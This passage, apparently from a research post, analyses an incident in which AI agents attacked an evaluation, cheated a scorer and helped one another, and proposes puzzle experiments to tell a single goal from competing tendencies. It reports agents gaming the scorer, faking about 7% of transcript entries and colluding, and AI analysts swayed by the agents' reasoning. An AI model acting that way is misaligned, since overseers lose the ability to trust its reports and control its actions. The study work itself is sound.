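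The agents might instead have been regulating something, such as their estimated chance of passing, by working until it was high enough. Within hours they had found an easier way to cheat, but they kept working because they thought the scorer would detect it, though OpenAI hadn't included that check. A regulator that believed its chance was still too low would have kept going, and so would an agent that wanted the highest possible chance, so we can't tell from the attack which they were.

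The evidence has other weaknesses. The investigators relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls their analysis "very credulous", because the reasoning of the agents they studied often swayed them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had faked, though those the investigators found were small tests. The agents showed little interest in altering their recorded reasoning, which makes it somewhat more trustworthy, but a stated reason may still not be the cause of an action.

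The main limitation was that the investigators couldn't run new tests on the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack. For instance, they couldn't give it a task it could solve and see whether it still helped the others. The investigation's scope also didn't include how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to cover this as well as the motives themselves.

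### Telling one goal from several tendencies or a regulated variable

Researchers could test these explanations safely with puzzles. An agent would have its own puzzle to solve and could spend some of its time helping another agent. After checking that it was able to do both, the researchers would change one thing at a time. The explanations predict different results:

| Change | One goal: as many solved puzzles as possible | Competing tendencies | Regulating its own chance of success at 90% |
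|---|---|---|---|
| The other agent asks for help, instead of a record simply showing that it is stuck | No difference | More help when asked | No difference |
| Helping would solve two other puzzles but lose the agent its own | Helps | Depends on which tendency is stronger | Doesn't help |
| Its own chance is already 90%, and it could raise this to 95% at no cost | Does so | Depends on what triggers each tendency | Stops at 90% |

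As with costs and set points, the researchers should estimate the strength of each tendency from some trials and use those estimates to predict the rest. Suppose a request adds 20 minutes of help and calling the other agent a teammate adds 10. If the two tendencies add up, doing both should add about 30. If it doesn't, they combine in some other way, and the researchers would have to test any proposed rule on new trials.

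An agent that stops at a 90% chance of success might also have a single goal that is fully met at that level. The researchers could check by making the puzzle easier, so that the agent's chance rose to 99%. An agent that aimed for exactly 90% would then make its own work worse, while one that aimed for at least 90% would leave its work alone.

Researchers could get further evidence by altering the network's internal activity. If a single internal value combined the agent's own success with the other agent's, changing that value should affect both how hard the agent works on its own puzzle and how much it helps. If working on its puzzle and helping were separate tendencies, researchers should be able to weaken the agent's response to requests without changing how it works when nobody asks for anything.
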